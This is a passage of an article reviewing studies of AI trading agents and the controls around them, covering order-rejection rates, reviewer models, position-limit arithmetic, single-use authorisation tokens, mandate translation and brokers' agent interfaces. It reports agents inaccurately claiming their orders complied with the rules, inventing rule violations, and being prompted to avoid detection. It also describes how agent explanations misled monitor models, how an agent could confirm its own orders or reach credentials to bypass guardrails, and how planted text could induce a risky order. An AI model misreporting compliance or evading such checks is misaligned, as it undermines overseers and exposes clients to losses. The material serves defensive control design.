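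One order from an earlier run shows why the separation is useful. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trading under the Chinese rules, which forbid orders more than 10% away from the previous day's close. It wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. A reviewer checking whether the model could state the rule would have found that it could, but the engine still rejected the order.

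The table gives results for the three models that finished enough sessions. The last column is calculated from the first two. It matters because Luo and colleagues count a session without orders as having a rejection rate of zero.

| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions without an order | Orders rejected in the other sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | about 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 10.7% | about 13% |
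| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | about 23% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest headline rate, largely because it often did not trade. When it did trade, its rate was slightly worse than Claude Fable's. A firm that compares agents by counting rejections should divide by the number of proposals and also check how large that number is. Otherwise, an agent that rarely trades will appear to be following its mandate well.

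Essentially all of Claude Fable's rejections were for breaches of market rules. For Kimi, rule breaches made up 11.8 of the 18.9 percentage points, and the rest were practical failures such as trying to sell shares it did not hold.

These rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for an agent with a cautious mandate. In a third of the planned sessions, the prompt told the agent that its only goal was profit and that it should "Push every boundary". In another third, it told the agent to avoid detection and look for loopholes. Half of the sessions also gave the agent an aggressive personality. For all three models, aggressive agents had a higher percentage of orders rejected than conservative ones: 14.6% against 3.2% for Astra, 13.7% against 9.2% for Claude Fable and 28.8% against 9.0% for Kimi. The comparison is rough because the groups traded on different price paths. But the conservative agents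 also had orders rejected, and a firm should expect some rejections from an agent with a careful prompt.

The agents also lacked some of the information they needed. The standard prompt rounded prices and left out how many shares the agent had bought that day and therefore could not resell until the next. Even when the prompt gave full information, the engine rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Claude Fable's, based on fewer sessions.

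### Monitors that read the trader's explanation

Luo and colleagues also asked models whether to approve 256 orders from the earlier DeepSeek runs, half of which the engine had rejected. When Claude Fable saw only the rules, the account and the order, it wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders. When the researchers added the trader's explanation, it wrongly approved 19. When they also told it to check the order and each factual claim against the account figures, it wrongly approved 2. It never refused a good order in these three tests.

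The effect was clear only for Claude Fable. The other three models approved between 12% and 20% of the bad orders without the explanation, and adding it made no measurable difference. The result still supports keeping an agent's own explanation off the approval screen, or at least showing it only after the approver has seen the order and the firm's records. It also suggests that a firm using a second model as a reviewer should tell that model exactly which figures to check.

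Models did less well at spotting market manipulation in lists of trades that a program had generated. The four models scored between 61% and 71% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A simple statistical classifier that used the same visible trades scored 89%, although it had been trained on 900 labelled examples. The models had also relied on account names that revealed the trader's role. Replacing those names with neutral ones had lowered their scores by between 8 and 18 points.

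### Repairs to violations that did not exist

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran five models as trading agents at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The agents traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares in practice accounts of $10,000, and made decisions every four hours. One version of each agent received written rules in three tiers, with hard limits at the top and the client's preferences at the bottom. Before trading, it had to list the rules it had checked. A separate program then tested its decisions against the account records.

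The pass rate on the hard rules was 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.88 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.83 for Grok 4.20, 0.68 for GPT-5.4 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. Some failures began when price movements pushed a holding past its limit, so not every failure reflects a bad order. Profit was not a reliable guide to compliance, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained a little over 5.7% in the month but had pass rates 20 percentage points apart.

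In the oddest case, on 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 sold parts of two holdings to correct a breach of the 15% limit on any one asset, although according to the checking program neither holding had been over the limit. The agent reported ether at 15.10% and solana at 15.43%. It cited the correct rule, explained the order of priority, sold $61.88 of ether and $96.76 of solana, and put the money into bitcoin.

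This failure differs from drift, and a pre-trade check is poorly suited to catching it. The repair trades broke no rule. Suppose the example agent values a $900,000 holding at $1.05 million and proposes to sell $60,000 of it. The order is small, the book owns the shares and every limit still holds afterwards, so the check accepts it and produces no reason code. The loss would usually be small too, perhaps a few dollars in costs. The risk is that the agent still has the wrong value for its holding and may use it for a purchase an hour later.

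The agent's explanation would not have helped a reviewer much. On 1 May the same model reported that its cash had fallen to 9.92% of the account, below the 10% minimum, and that ether stood at 15.06%. These violations were real, and it corrected both by selling $60 of ether. The two reports cite rules and give precise percentages in much the same way, so a reviewer could tell them apart only by checking the account records. A firm could require the agent to name the holding and the rule behind any corrective order, and have software check both against the firm's own records before the order goes out.

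At other times DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no explanation. On 2 May it made several trades that broke no rule, without mentioning any rule in 30 messages, and it did the same in 13 of its other 162 decision rounds. Zhao and colleagues score compliance and explanation separately because an agent can comply without explaining its reasoning, or explain its reasoning and still be wrong.

### Limits that require addition

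The models triggered the 15% limit more often than any other rule. GPT-5.4 triggered it 31 times per 100 decisions, and Qwen3-Max 36 times. Zhao and colleagues found that the models had generally added up their exposure incorrectly rather than ignored the limit.

On 5 May GPT-5.4 put its solana holding at about 13.66% of the account and reasoned that "adding $600 keeps SOL below the 15% cap". The account was worth roughly $10,000, so $600 would add about 6 percentage points. The checking program calculated the resulting holding as 19.44%. Two hours later a second order, for $900, took it to 28.04%.

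This resembles the example agent's six purchases of $190,000, except that GPT-5.4 could see its current holding and still got the sum wrong. The position test from that example would have rejected both orders. Models can do this addition, and one that runs the calculation in code should rarely get it wrong, but nothing forces the agent to do this before every order. That is a good reason to do the sum outside the agent.

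Qwen3-Max made a related mistake by treating the limit as a target. On the first day it bought ether worth exactly 15% of its account, and a price rise soon took the holding to 15.69%. The agent flagged the excess and wrote that the rules did not cover holdings pushed over the limit by a price rise, which was a fair criticism of the mandate. It then trimmed the holding back to exactly 15%, again leaving no room for the price to rise.

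### Agents that kept to a cash rule

In November, Wang (2026) took a more favourable view of how well agents follow rules in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. The study replayed three periods of the US stock market, in 2020, 2022 and 2026, and let agents trade shares in 56 large companies once a week. Across 91 runs of six models, the agents' picks performed about as well as randomly chosen shares from the same industry, but changing the agents' instructions greatly affected how much they invested.

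In a separate test on nine stocks and index funds, Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, telling it to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The agent's average allocation to stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and it fell in all six comparisons. Its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. A rule to hold 30% in cash at all times lowered the allocation to stocks by 36.7 points, and a 50% rule lowered it by 49.6.

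These effects are strong, but they are an imperfect measure of compliance. A 30% cash floor requires even a fully invested agent to cut its stocks by at most 30 percentage points. Luna cut them by more, so the rule seems to have made it more cautious in general. An agent can also break the rule on some days and still comply on average. Wang does show that one clear sentence can shift an agent's behavior a long way in the intended direction.

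The finding on borrowing also needs careful interpretation, because the prompt had told the models that they could borrow. Three models traded in accounts that allowed positions worth up to twice their capital, and none of them used the option to borrow. Their positions averaged 47% of capital, and the highest figure in any run, 125%, came from price moves between decisions. This restraint is reassuring, but it is little evidence of what the models would do if borrowing were prohibited and they were under pressure to make money.

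Wang's favourable results and Zhao and colleagues' poor ones are probably compatible. An agent can keep to a cash floor by checking one figure and leaving a margin, but to keep within a limit on each holding it must combine the holding, the new order and a moving price, for every asset and every order. The numerical cash target in FinPersona-Bench, which the cautious agents met perfectly, was the easiest rule. Agents may therefore be fairly good at rules about how much risk to take and worse at rules that need exact bookkeeping. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and markets, but giving one agent both kinds of rule would test it.

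### The age of the models

Most of the models in these studies already have successors.

| Study | Models tested | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safder and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, each also in a mini version; GPT-5 mini; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; DeepSeek Chat; Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma 2 9B; Gemma 3 4B; Qwen2.5 7B | Newer generations have superseded all the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, as well as Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 |
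| Luo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have followed the first three; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is current |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-Max | Newer generations have superseded all but Grok 4.20, and xAI was working on Grok 4.8 in November |
| Wang | GPT-5.6 Luna; Gemini 3.5 Flash; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5; Llama 3.2 3B; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the prompt and borrowing tests | Claude Haiku 5.5 is recent; the other GPT, Claude and Gemini models belong to older generations |

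The arithmetic errors of GPT-5.4 and the invented violations of DeepSeek-V3.2 may well be rarer in current models. The results from Luo and colleagues are the best guide to recent models. The engine still rejected roughly one order in seven in the sessions where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 placed orders, although the prompts often encouraged rule-breaking. At that rate, an agent that proposes 20 orders a day would produce about three near misses daily.

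A firm can get a better estimate for its own agent by running it in shadow mode with its real mandate and data feeds. The firm should record the agent's reasoning, its proposal, the check's decision and the reviewer's verdict separately. It should also compare the holdings the agent is working from with the firm's own records, even when the check accepts the order. Otherwise the trial would record no fault when the agent proposes acceptable orders to correct violations that don't exist.

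## Separating the agent's proposal from the authority to trade

Simulated agents broke limits stated in their prompts, sometimes because of simple arithmetic errors. One remedy is to train the mandate into the agent. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that sets portfolio weights and was trained on six rules. Agents trained without the rules broke the mandate on 96–98% of test days. The agent trained on them still broke it on 4.8% of test days, or about one trading day a month, when it had no outside check.

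Another remedy is to take away the agent's power to trade, since it will sometimes be wrong. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes such a design, abbreviated to AIS, in which the agent infers what to buy and an independent program decides whether that exact order may go ahead. Computer security has long used the same principle in the "reference monitor", a mechanism that no request can bypass. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar sequence for agents in general: a structured proposal, a permission tied to one action, and an execution step that uses up the permission.

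### Two proposals, step by step

Suppose the example agent has already placed four orders this morning, each to buy $190,000 of shares in Northfield, a fictional company. Two have filled and two are waiting at the exchange. The agent now proposes a fifth purchase and, 17 minutes later, a sixth. Under AIS, each proposal is a form with fixed fields. Gong and colleagues call this form a financial action intent. The names, times and codes below are illustrative.

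| Field | Fifth purchase | Sixth purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and registered purpose | EQ-7, buys large US shares | Same |
| Accountable person | Head of the equity desk | Same |
| Mandate | Version 4, expires 31 December | Same |
| Rule set | Version 4.2 | Same |
| Order | Buy 1,900 Northfield shares at $100 or less | Same |
| Venue | New York Stock Exchange | Same |
| Time of holdings data | 10:14:05 | 10:31:20 |
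| Agent's reason | "Adds to a core holding" | "Opens a new position" |

The agent's reason has no effect on the decision, but it can help with diagnosis. Here it suggests that the agent has lost track of its first five orders.

The independent program combines the proposal with what the firm knows. In slightly simplified notation, the decision is

C(I, G, A, P, Q, S, H) → (token, reason code) or (denial, reason code),

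where I is the proposal, G the agent's identity and line of accountability, A the active mandate, P the current rule set, Q the quality of the input data, S the current holdings and other state, and H any human approval the firm requires.

| Step | Fifth purchase | Sixth purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | EQ-7 is registered and active | Same |
| Mandate and rules | Both versions are current | Same |
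| Data quality | Holdings are two seconds old | Holdings are three seconds old |
| Order tests | Permitted share, order type, size, venue and time | Same |
| Position test | $380,000 held + $380,000 unfilled + $190,000 = $950,000: pass | $380,000 held + $570,000 unfilled + $190,000 = $1,140,000: fail |
| Human approval | A trader approves this exact order | Not requested |
| Decision | ACCEPTED, with a token valid for 60 seconds | POSITION_LIMIT, with no token |
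| Execution | The execution system verifies the token and sends the order | The execution system has no token and sends nothing |

A token is a signed message that permits one action. The execution system sends the order only if four conditions hold:

- the independent program's signature is genuine
- the order matches the token's hash, a fingerprint calculated from all the fields
- the token has not expired
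- the token's serial number is unused.

If a software fault changes 1,900 shares to 2,900 after the trader has approved them, the fingerprint no longer matches and the execution system refuses the order. The operation that releases an order must also mark the serial number as used. Otherwise the system could release two copies that arrive together.

Fixed tests produce the reason code, so the same inputs always give the same code and an auditor can rerun the decision. The program should record every rule a proposal fails. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, DeepSeek tried to sell at a forbidden price, and the engine returned one code for the price and another for reselling shares bought that day. The resale code revealed a fact that the prompt had left out.

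The firm also has to verify the token late enough to catch errors made by its own order router. Knight's router turned 212 orders into millions after the earlier checks, so verifying a token on the way into the router would have changed nothing. Gong and colleagues want verification at every execution adapter, the software that connects to a bank or trading venue. A firm that splits its orders would probably need to go further and count each child order against a token that authorises 1,900 shares in total.

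### What the 48 cases test

Gong and colleagues built a prototype and ran 48 fixed cases through three versions of the system. The cases used the same twelve scenarios in each of four areas, which were treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each area had two valid actions, nine unauthorised ones and one authorised payment for a service that never arrived.

| Version | Unauthorised actions accepted, out of 36 | Valid actions accepted, out of 8 |
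| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct agent, with no independent check | 36 | 8 |
| "Prompt policy", with checks on the agent's side | 20 | 8 |
| AIS | 0 | 8 |

In the four cases of undelivered services, only AIS kept the transaction open. The other two versions marked it as complete.

These figures follow largely from how Gong and colleagues defined the versions. They called no live model. The direct agent had nothing that could refuse an action, so it accepted all 36. The prompt-policy version stopped excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It accepted outdated rules, injected instructions, changed recipients, changed payment routes and reused authorisations in each of four areas, for a total of 20 cases. For instance, it had no means of catching a change made after its check.

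The test shows that the prototype blocks the attacks Gong and colleagues designed it to block, which is useful to know because software often fails to do what its designers specified. The test can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the program is deterministic and the four areas repeat the same nine attacks. If the 36 trials had been random, seeing no failures would have implied, with 95% confidence, a true failure rate below about 8%. As Gong and colleagues make clear, the test also doesn't measure how often a real agent proposes a bad order.

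The prototype also wasn't tested against simultaneous orders, stolen keys or a compromised control program. The 48 cases don't include six $190,000 orders submitted at once, which would be a good test of AIS. Eight valid cases also provide little evidence of how often it wrongly rejects orders. The lost trading can be substantial. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi and Bose, 2026) found that one set of controls cut a model's two-sided fills (completed trades on both the buying and selling sides) by about 15%.

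### From a written mandate to testable rules

AIS needs rules that a program can test, but a mandate is usually prose. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a simulation where an agent manages $1 million of S&P 500 shares. Before trading starts, OpenPM turns the mandate into typed limits, which are named settings with numerical values. "Conservative" means at most 5% in one share, at most 30 different shares and 10% in cash. "Balanced" means at most 10% in one share and 20 different shares, and "aggressive" means at most 25% in one share and 10 different shares. Another firm might choose other numbers, but once it has chosen, the limits settle whether 12% in one share is a breach or a difference in style.

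For free text, such as a description of a cautious retiree, an LLM fills in the same settings and rates its confidence. If its confidence is low or the text contradicts itself, OpenPM flags the mandate and applies the balanced limits. This keeps an experiment running but would be a poor policy for a firm, because a client who wrote a muddled request for caution could get a 10% limit instead of 5%. The agent should have no authority to trade under an unclear mandate until the person responsible for the mandate has clarified it.

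In OpenPM, a program called the critic trims a portfolio until it fits the limits, instead of rejecting it as AIS does. In 90 portfolios that five models built under the balanced mandate, the critic never had to enforce the limits of 10% per holding and 20 shares, although the largest holding was exactly 10% in 24 of them. It did trim 37 portfolios to meet a separate liquidity limit that was not directly visible to the models. The models chose percentages for a portfolio that started in cash, so they didn't have to add an order to an existing holding, the calculation GPT-5.4 got wrong in LiveMACE.

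On a trading desk, trimming orders could hide near misses. If the check cut a $230,000 order to $200,000 without flagging it, there would be no rejection to investigate, and the order sent would differ from the one the agent proposed. OpenPM logs both the proposed and the executed weights, but rejecting the order and requiring a new proposal is still safer. It also works with a token tied to one exact order.

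An LLM can introduce errors when it translates a mandate into rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text does not support or misstate a condition. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reduces the risk by having the model fill in only a small template, which a conventional program then converts into rules. The results were faithful for 95.7% of 714 sentences. If errors were independent, the translation of a 12-sentence mandate would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, but a person can easily check a mandate that short line by line.

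Translated rules can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a model to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a language for access rules. A conventional program checked the translated rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the policy's text. The translation covered more of the policy than an earlier hand-written version, which implemented 23 rules. But in replays of recorded ordinary tasks, the new rules blocked 94% to 100% of the tasks in which the agent tried to change a record.

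The two rules that blocked the agent most often required it to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change. Many of the blocks may have been correct under the policy, and Mondl and colleagues aimed to measure coverage, not usefulness. Still, an agent that can change almost nothing is of little use, and they warn that developers may turn off the protection because of such friction. A firm should test its translated mandate with both orders it wants to accept and orders it wants to stop.

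### Requiring a proof for every order

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a check based on Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. An AI model called Aristotle first translates the firm's policies into Lean. Each order then needs a proof that it satisfies every rule. If Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies proofs, accepts the proof, the order goes ahead; otherwise, the system blocks it.

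| | AIS | Lean 4 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition for sending an order | It passes every test and matches its token | The kernel verifies a proof that it meets the rules |
| Explanation of a rejection | A fixed reason code | A technical error that a language model puts into plain English |
| Protection after approval | A single-use token tied to the order | A gateway that forwards the original request |
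| Test of the design | 48 fixed cases | None reported |

For the example mandate, the two designs would nearly always agree. An ordinary program can reliably check that $1,140,000 is more than $1,000,000, so a proof for each order adds little. Proofs are more useful for showing that a rule holds for every possible order. Amazon, for example, used Lean to prove that a Cedar rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. A trading firm could try to prove that no sequence of accepted purchases can take a position above $1 million, whichever orders fill first. Such a proof would fail if the check ignored unfilled orders, a mistake that a few test cases might miss.

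Some of Rashie and Rashi's claims go further than the evidence. Their figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, not from tests on trading orders, and an agent that takes several seconds to decide hardly needs that speed. They also argue that a filter that works 99.9% of the time would fail the market access rule's requirement of exclusive control. But that requirement concerns who controls the safeguards, and the rule requires the safeguards to be "reasonably designed", not mathematically certain.

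### When the written rule is wrong

Neither design can detect a rule that fails to express what the firm meant. Rashie and Rashi give this sample policy: "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." The policy could limit each trade or the day's total, and a translator could express either version in Lean. If the model chose the limit on each trade, an agent could spend 9% of that capital six times with a valid proof every time, and AIS would issue a valid token for each trade.

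Rashie and Rashi describe how an attacker could also exploit the translation by tricking the model into treating a restricted action as a permitted one. The kernel would then approve the breach. A fixed table that links each financial term to one symbol makes this harder.

Badly set limits are also a problem in conventional trading. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA found that firms had set unreasonable pre-trade thresholds for capital and credit. A program would enforce such a threshold exactly as set, even though it is unreasonable.

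The best defence is probably to have someone who has not seen the translated rules write test orders from the prose mandate and state the expected result of each. For the position limit, one order might take a holding to exactly $1,000,000, another might take it to $1,000,100, and a pair of orders could split a purchase between Alphabet's two share classes. Rashie and Rashi's plan begins in shadow mode, comparing the kernel's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Starting in shadow mode would suit AIS equally well.

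AIS is useful once someone has found an error, because each decision record includes the rule version and the holdings used. The firm can rerun past decisions under the corrected rule and list the orders it should have stopped.

### When the position data are stale

A check can also apply the right rule to outdated data. If the firm's records show no Northfield shares but the book actually holds $950,000 of them, both designs will accept another $190,000, and Lean would correctly prove that $190,000 is below the $1 million limit.

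Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested this problem with simultaneous requests. In their scripted test, 256 operations tried to draw on a budget with room for 50. Systems that read the budget and acted on it in separate steps let through about 80 on average, while those that locked or reserved the budget let through exactly 50. The simplest remedy is to finish processing each proposal before checking the next. This can slow a busy system, but the delay would not be noticeable on a desk whose agent makes 20 proposals a day.

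Human approval leaves more time for the data to change. Suppose the fifth Northfield order waits 20 minutes for a trader, and another $190,000 purchase goes through in the meantime. Rechecking the position before execution prevents a breach, but the system then rejects an order the trader has approved. In Peng and Wu's tests with competing requests, this happened to every pending approval when the system relied on rechecking alone. If the system reserves room under the limit while the trader decides, the approval remains valid and the system can refuse the competing order immediately. The reservations should expire, or a queue of unread proposals could use up the whole limit.

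A recheck should focus on changes that affect whether an order is safe. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, distinguish between refusing an action after any update and testing whether the update affects its safety. Account data change constantly, so refusing an order after any change would block many good orders. The mandate rarely changes, so a strict version check suits it better. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rejecting any authorisation tied to an outdated version.

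All these methods rely on the firm's records being accurate. Peng and Wu's guarantee holds only if every change to the records goes through the controlled system, so a trader who buys Northfield by hand on another screen could break it. Outside systems, such as a broker's, often cannot take part in the firm's database transaction. If the connection drops just after the firm sends an order, the firm may not know whether the broker received it. It should keep the $190,000 reserved and not issue a new token for the same purchase until it has checked with the broker.

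Gong and colleagues want the system to refuse orders when it cannot verify important data. But an old holdings figure can look valid, so the check needs a maximum age for holdings data. A wrong figure with a recent timestamp would still pass, and the firm would find the error only by comparing its records with the broker's.

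## What brokers' interfaces for AI agents prevent and allow

An investor who connects an AI agent to a retail broker may have no independent check like AIS, so the broker's interface can be the last control before an order reaches the market. These interfaces spread quickly in 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the US broker Public began offering agents on 31 March, and Robinhood followed on 27 May. Most agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model use outside tools, such as those that fetch prices or place orders.

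In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the documented safeguards in brokers' interfaces and open-source projects for agents that trade options. They found that limits on an order's size were more common than limits on its potential loss.

### How 26 systems scored

Wang and Saxena searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found 215 projects that qualified as options agents or tools for them. More than half had appeared in the two weeks around a single programming competition. They then chose 26 systems to examine in depth:

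- all eight broker interfaces they found
- both academic systems they found
- all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity
- nine less popular projects, picked to cover other designs.

They scored each system on 18 safeguards. A safeguard earned full marks only if it worked outside the model, through code, settings or the platform's rules. It earned partial marks if it was optional, if it depended on the model following an instruction or if the agent could clear it alone.

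| Finding | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can execute with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach unbounded loss | 13 of 26, including 6 of the 8 broker interfaces |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before entry | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Authenticate their text sources or cross-check market data | None of 26 |

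The count of ten is slightly high because Wang and Saxena treat mandatory human approval as a pre-trade limit. The Interactive Brokers and TradeStation interfaces, two of the three broker interfaces that qualify, appear to have qualified this way. The four systems that enforce a maximum loss are Robinhood, Alpaca and two small projects with three stars in total.

A reviewer should trace an order through the code to see whether the limits are applied. Webull's interface contains limits on an order's value and quantity, but neither of the functions that check options orders uses them. Knight also had an account limit that its order checks did not use.

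These scores describe public documents at one moment, and nobody placed test orders. An undocumented safeguard scored zero even if it was good, and a documented one counted even if a customer had switched it off. One person scored the first systems, and an AI model helped to score the 13 added later. No second person scored the systems independently, so some borderline scores could easily change.

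Wang and Saxena assumed the most permissive settings and the highest level of options approval a customer could have. They therefore counted a system as able to reach unbounded loss if some customers could give an agent that power, even though many accounts would not allow it. Nine of the 26 systems were hand-picked, so the totals are a poor estimate of how common each weakness is. Among the other 17, 11 could reach unbounded loss. The study found no public report of an autonomous options agent causing a loss.

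### The missing leg

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until the option expires. The seller of the put receives a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer chooses to sell.

Wang and Saxena's main example is a bull put spread, which makes money if a share does not fall much. The agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys another with a $95 strike, and these are the spread's two legs. It receives a net $1 a share, or $100 per contract. If the share price collapses, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95. It loses $5 a share, less the $1 it received, or $400 per contract.

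If the agent leaves out the $95 put, it still has to buy at $100 but has no guaranteed price at which to sell.

| Share price at expiry | Result with both legs | Result without the $95 put |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The direction of the trade and the number of contracts stay the same, but the worst loss is about 25 times as large. This slightly overstates the loss, because an agent that skips the second put also saves its cost. If that put cost $0.40 a share, the worst loss would be $9,860. The saving also makes the unprotected trade a little more profitable whenever the share ends above $95, so a firm that judges an agent on a few quiet months could reward it for dropping the protection.

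With call options, which give the right to buy, the loss from the same omission has no maximum because a share price can rise without limit.

An agent might leave out a leg by mistake, or because someone induced it to through text that it reads. Wang and Saxena point out that this text need not contain anything false, so a filter that looks for fabricated facts or hidden instructions could miss it. A check on the order itself works the same way in either case.

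### Limits on structure and worst loss

The example equity agent can only buy shares, so it can't lose more than it pays for them. Its $200,000 cap on an order therefore also caps the loss from that order. With options, the size of an order doesn't determine how much the agent can lose.

If the firm allowed this agent to trade options, the mandate would need a list of permitted structures and a maximum loss in dollars, calculated from all the legs together. Suppose it permitted only put spreads with a maximum loss of $2,000 per order. The pre-trade check would accept five of the spreads above and reject a single $100 put sold alone, because that put is not a spread and could lose more than $2,000.

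The check also has to test the position that would remain after the order. An agent could open a complete spread on Monday and sell the $95 put on Tuesday. Tuesday's order is a small sale of an existing holding, so it could pass a check of the order alone. A spread can also be left unprotected if the short leg fills and the long leg doesn't. One of the hackathon projects avoids this by sending both legs as a single order.

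A human approver may not catch an order outside the agent's mandate. Wang and Saxena note that a spread without its protective leg looks like a routine order that collects a payment. The approver would be more likely to catch it if the screen also showed the most the order could lose.

### Controls at Robinhood, tastytrade and Alpaca

The three brokers protect customers at different points.

| | Robinhood | tastytrade | Alpaca |
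| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the agent can trade | A separate account | Any account its credentials can reach | The account linked to its keys |
| Confirmation before an order | Customer approval, on by default | A token the agent obtains itself | None in the options order tool |
| Main limit on size | Money in the separate account | $50,000 of buying power per order by default | The account's buying power |
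| Uncovered options | Not offered | Available if the account's approval level permits | Not offered |

Robinhood's separate account is a simple and useful limit on trading, since an agent can't spend money the customer has not put there. But the agent can still view the positions, balances and transactions in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

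Robinhood's approval step appears to have become stricter. At the launch in May, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Its later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approval of each trade as the default, although Finder reported that approvals were still rolling out. Customers can waive approval, and Robinhood warns on its support page that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation.

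tastytrade's interface has more technical checks. tastytrade's *MCP Server* describes a read-only switch, a cap on each order's effect on buying power and a refusal to trade in frozen accounts. Each result also lists any checks that did not run, which would have helped the Citigroup trader whose price feed was down. Live trading is the default, though, so a customer who forgets to choose the practice setting will trade with real money.

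Losses can exceed the $50,000 cap because it limits buying power, the money available for new trades, and brokers often reserve only part of an uncovered option's worst loss. If the broker reserved $2,000 for each $100 put, the cap would allow 25 contracts with a combined worst loss of $247,500.

Alpaca starts customers in a practice account, according to *alpaca-mcp-server*, the listing for its interface in Glama's directory. Customers can also restrict the agent to chosen groups of tools, such as market data. Once the agent has the order tools and live keys, its orders "execute directly", in Alpaca's words. Alpaca advises customers to review AI-generated orders before confirming them, but its options order tool has no confirmation step, so any review has to happen in the customer's own AI program.

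Alpaca's most important protection is outside the agent interface. Alpaca does not support uncovered short options, so Wang and Saxena treat the missing-leg order as impossible there. But Alpaca's *Options Trading* lists cash-secured puts as permitted, and these are puts sold by an account with enough cash to buy the shares. If the account has $10,000 to spare, the $100 put without its other leg is a cash-secured put, and it can still lose $9,900. Robinhood permits the same trade. The brokers' rule ensures that the customer can pay, but a firm that wants to limit the loss to $400 has to set that limit itself.

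The brokers also treat repeated orders differently. If a connection fails and the agent resends an order with the same identifier, Alpaca rejects the duplicate, according to Glama's *Place Option Order*, a copy of the tool's description. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* warns that the broker does not remove duplicates, so the agent should look for the first order before trying again. A firm that moves an agent to another broker should repeat its tests, because the worst outcome the same code can cause may be different there.

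### When the agent confirms its own order

tastytrade's confirmation uses a single-use token much like the one in AIS. The agent first requests a dry run, which simulates the order and returns a token. The token lasts 60 seconds and works only for the order that the agent simulated.

tastytrade's server runs its own checks but, unlike the program that issues tokens in AIS, it does not have the customer's mandate, and the agent both requests the token and uses it. An agent that has wrongly decided to sell an uncovered put will simulate that put, receive a token and submit the same put. The confirmation shows that the agent was consistent, but nobody else has considered whether the trade was a good idea.

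tastytrade's own descriptions of human approval don't quite agree. In its launch announcement, tastytrade said that "the account owner must confirm every trade". Its legal disclosures, by contrast, allow "automated or unattended trading" and make the customer responsible for it, as tastytrade sets out there. The disclosures fit the documented token process better, because nothing in that process requires a person.

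Some other companies use weaker confirmations, and others use stronger ones. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, by default requires an agent to mark a dangerous request as "acknowledged", which the agent can do by itself. *Approval Mode*, part of the documentation for the blockchain network Base, describes a separate link through which the user approves each transaction. This is closer to what Wang and Saxena recommend: a confirmation that goes through a channel the agent does not control, is tied to the exact order and shows its maximum loss. Even with a separate link, the agent may be able to approve the transaction itself if it can operate the user's browser.

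According to tastytrade, an agent cannot skip the guardrails because the server enforces them, but customers run this server on their own computers and give it their trading credentials. An agent that can read those credentials and run code might be able to send orders directly to tastytrade's ordinary trading system, which recommends a dry run but doesn't require one. The firm should keep the server and its credentials on a machine the agent can't access.

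### FINRA, the SEC and Congress

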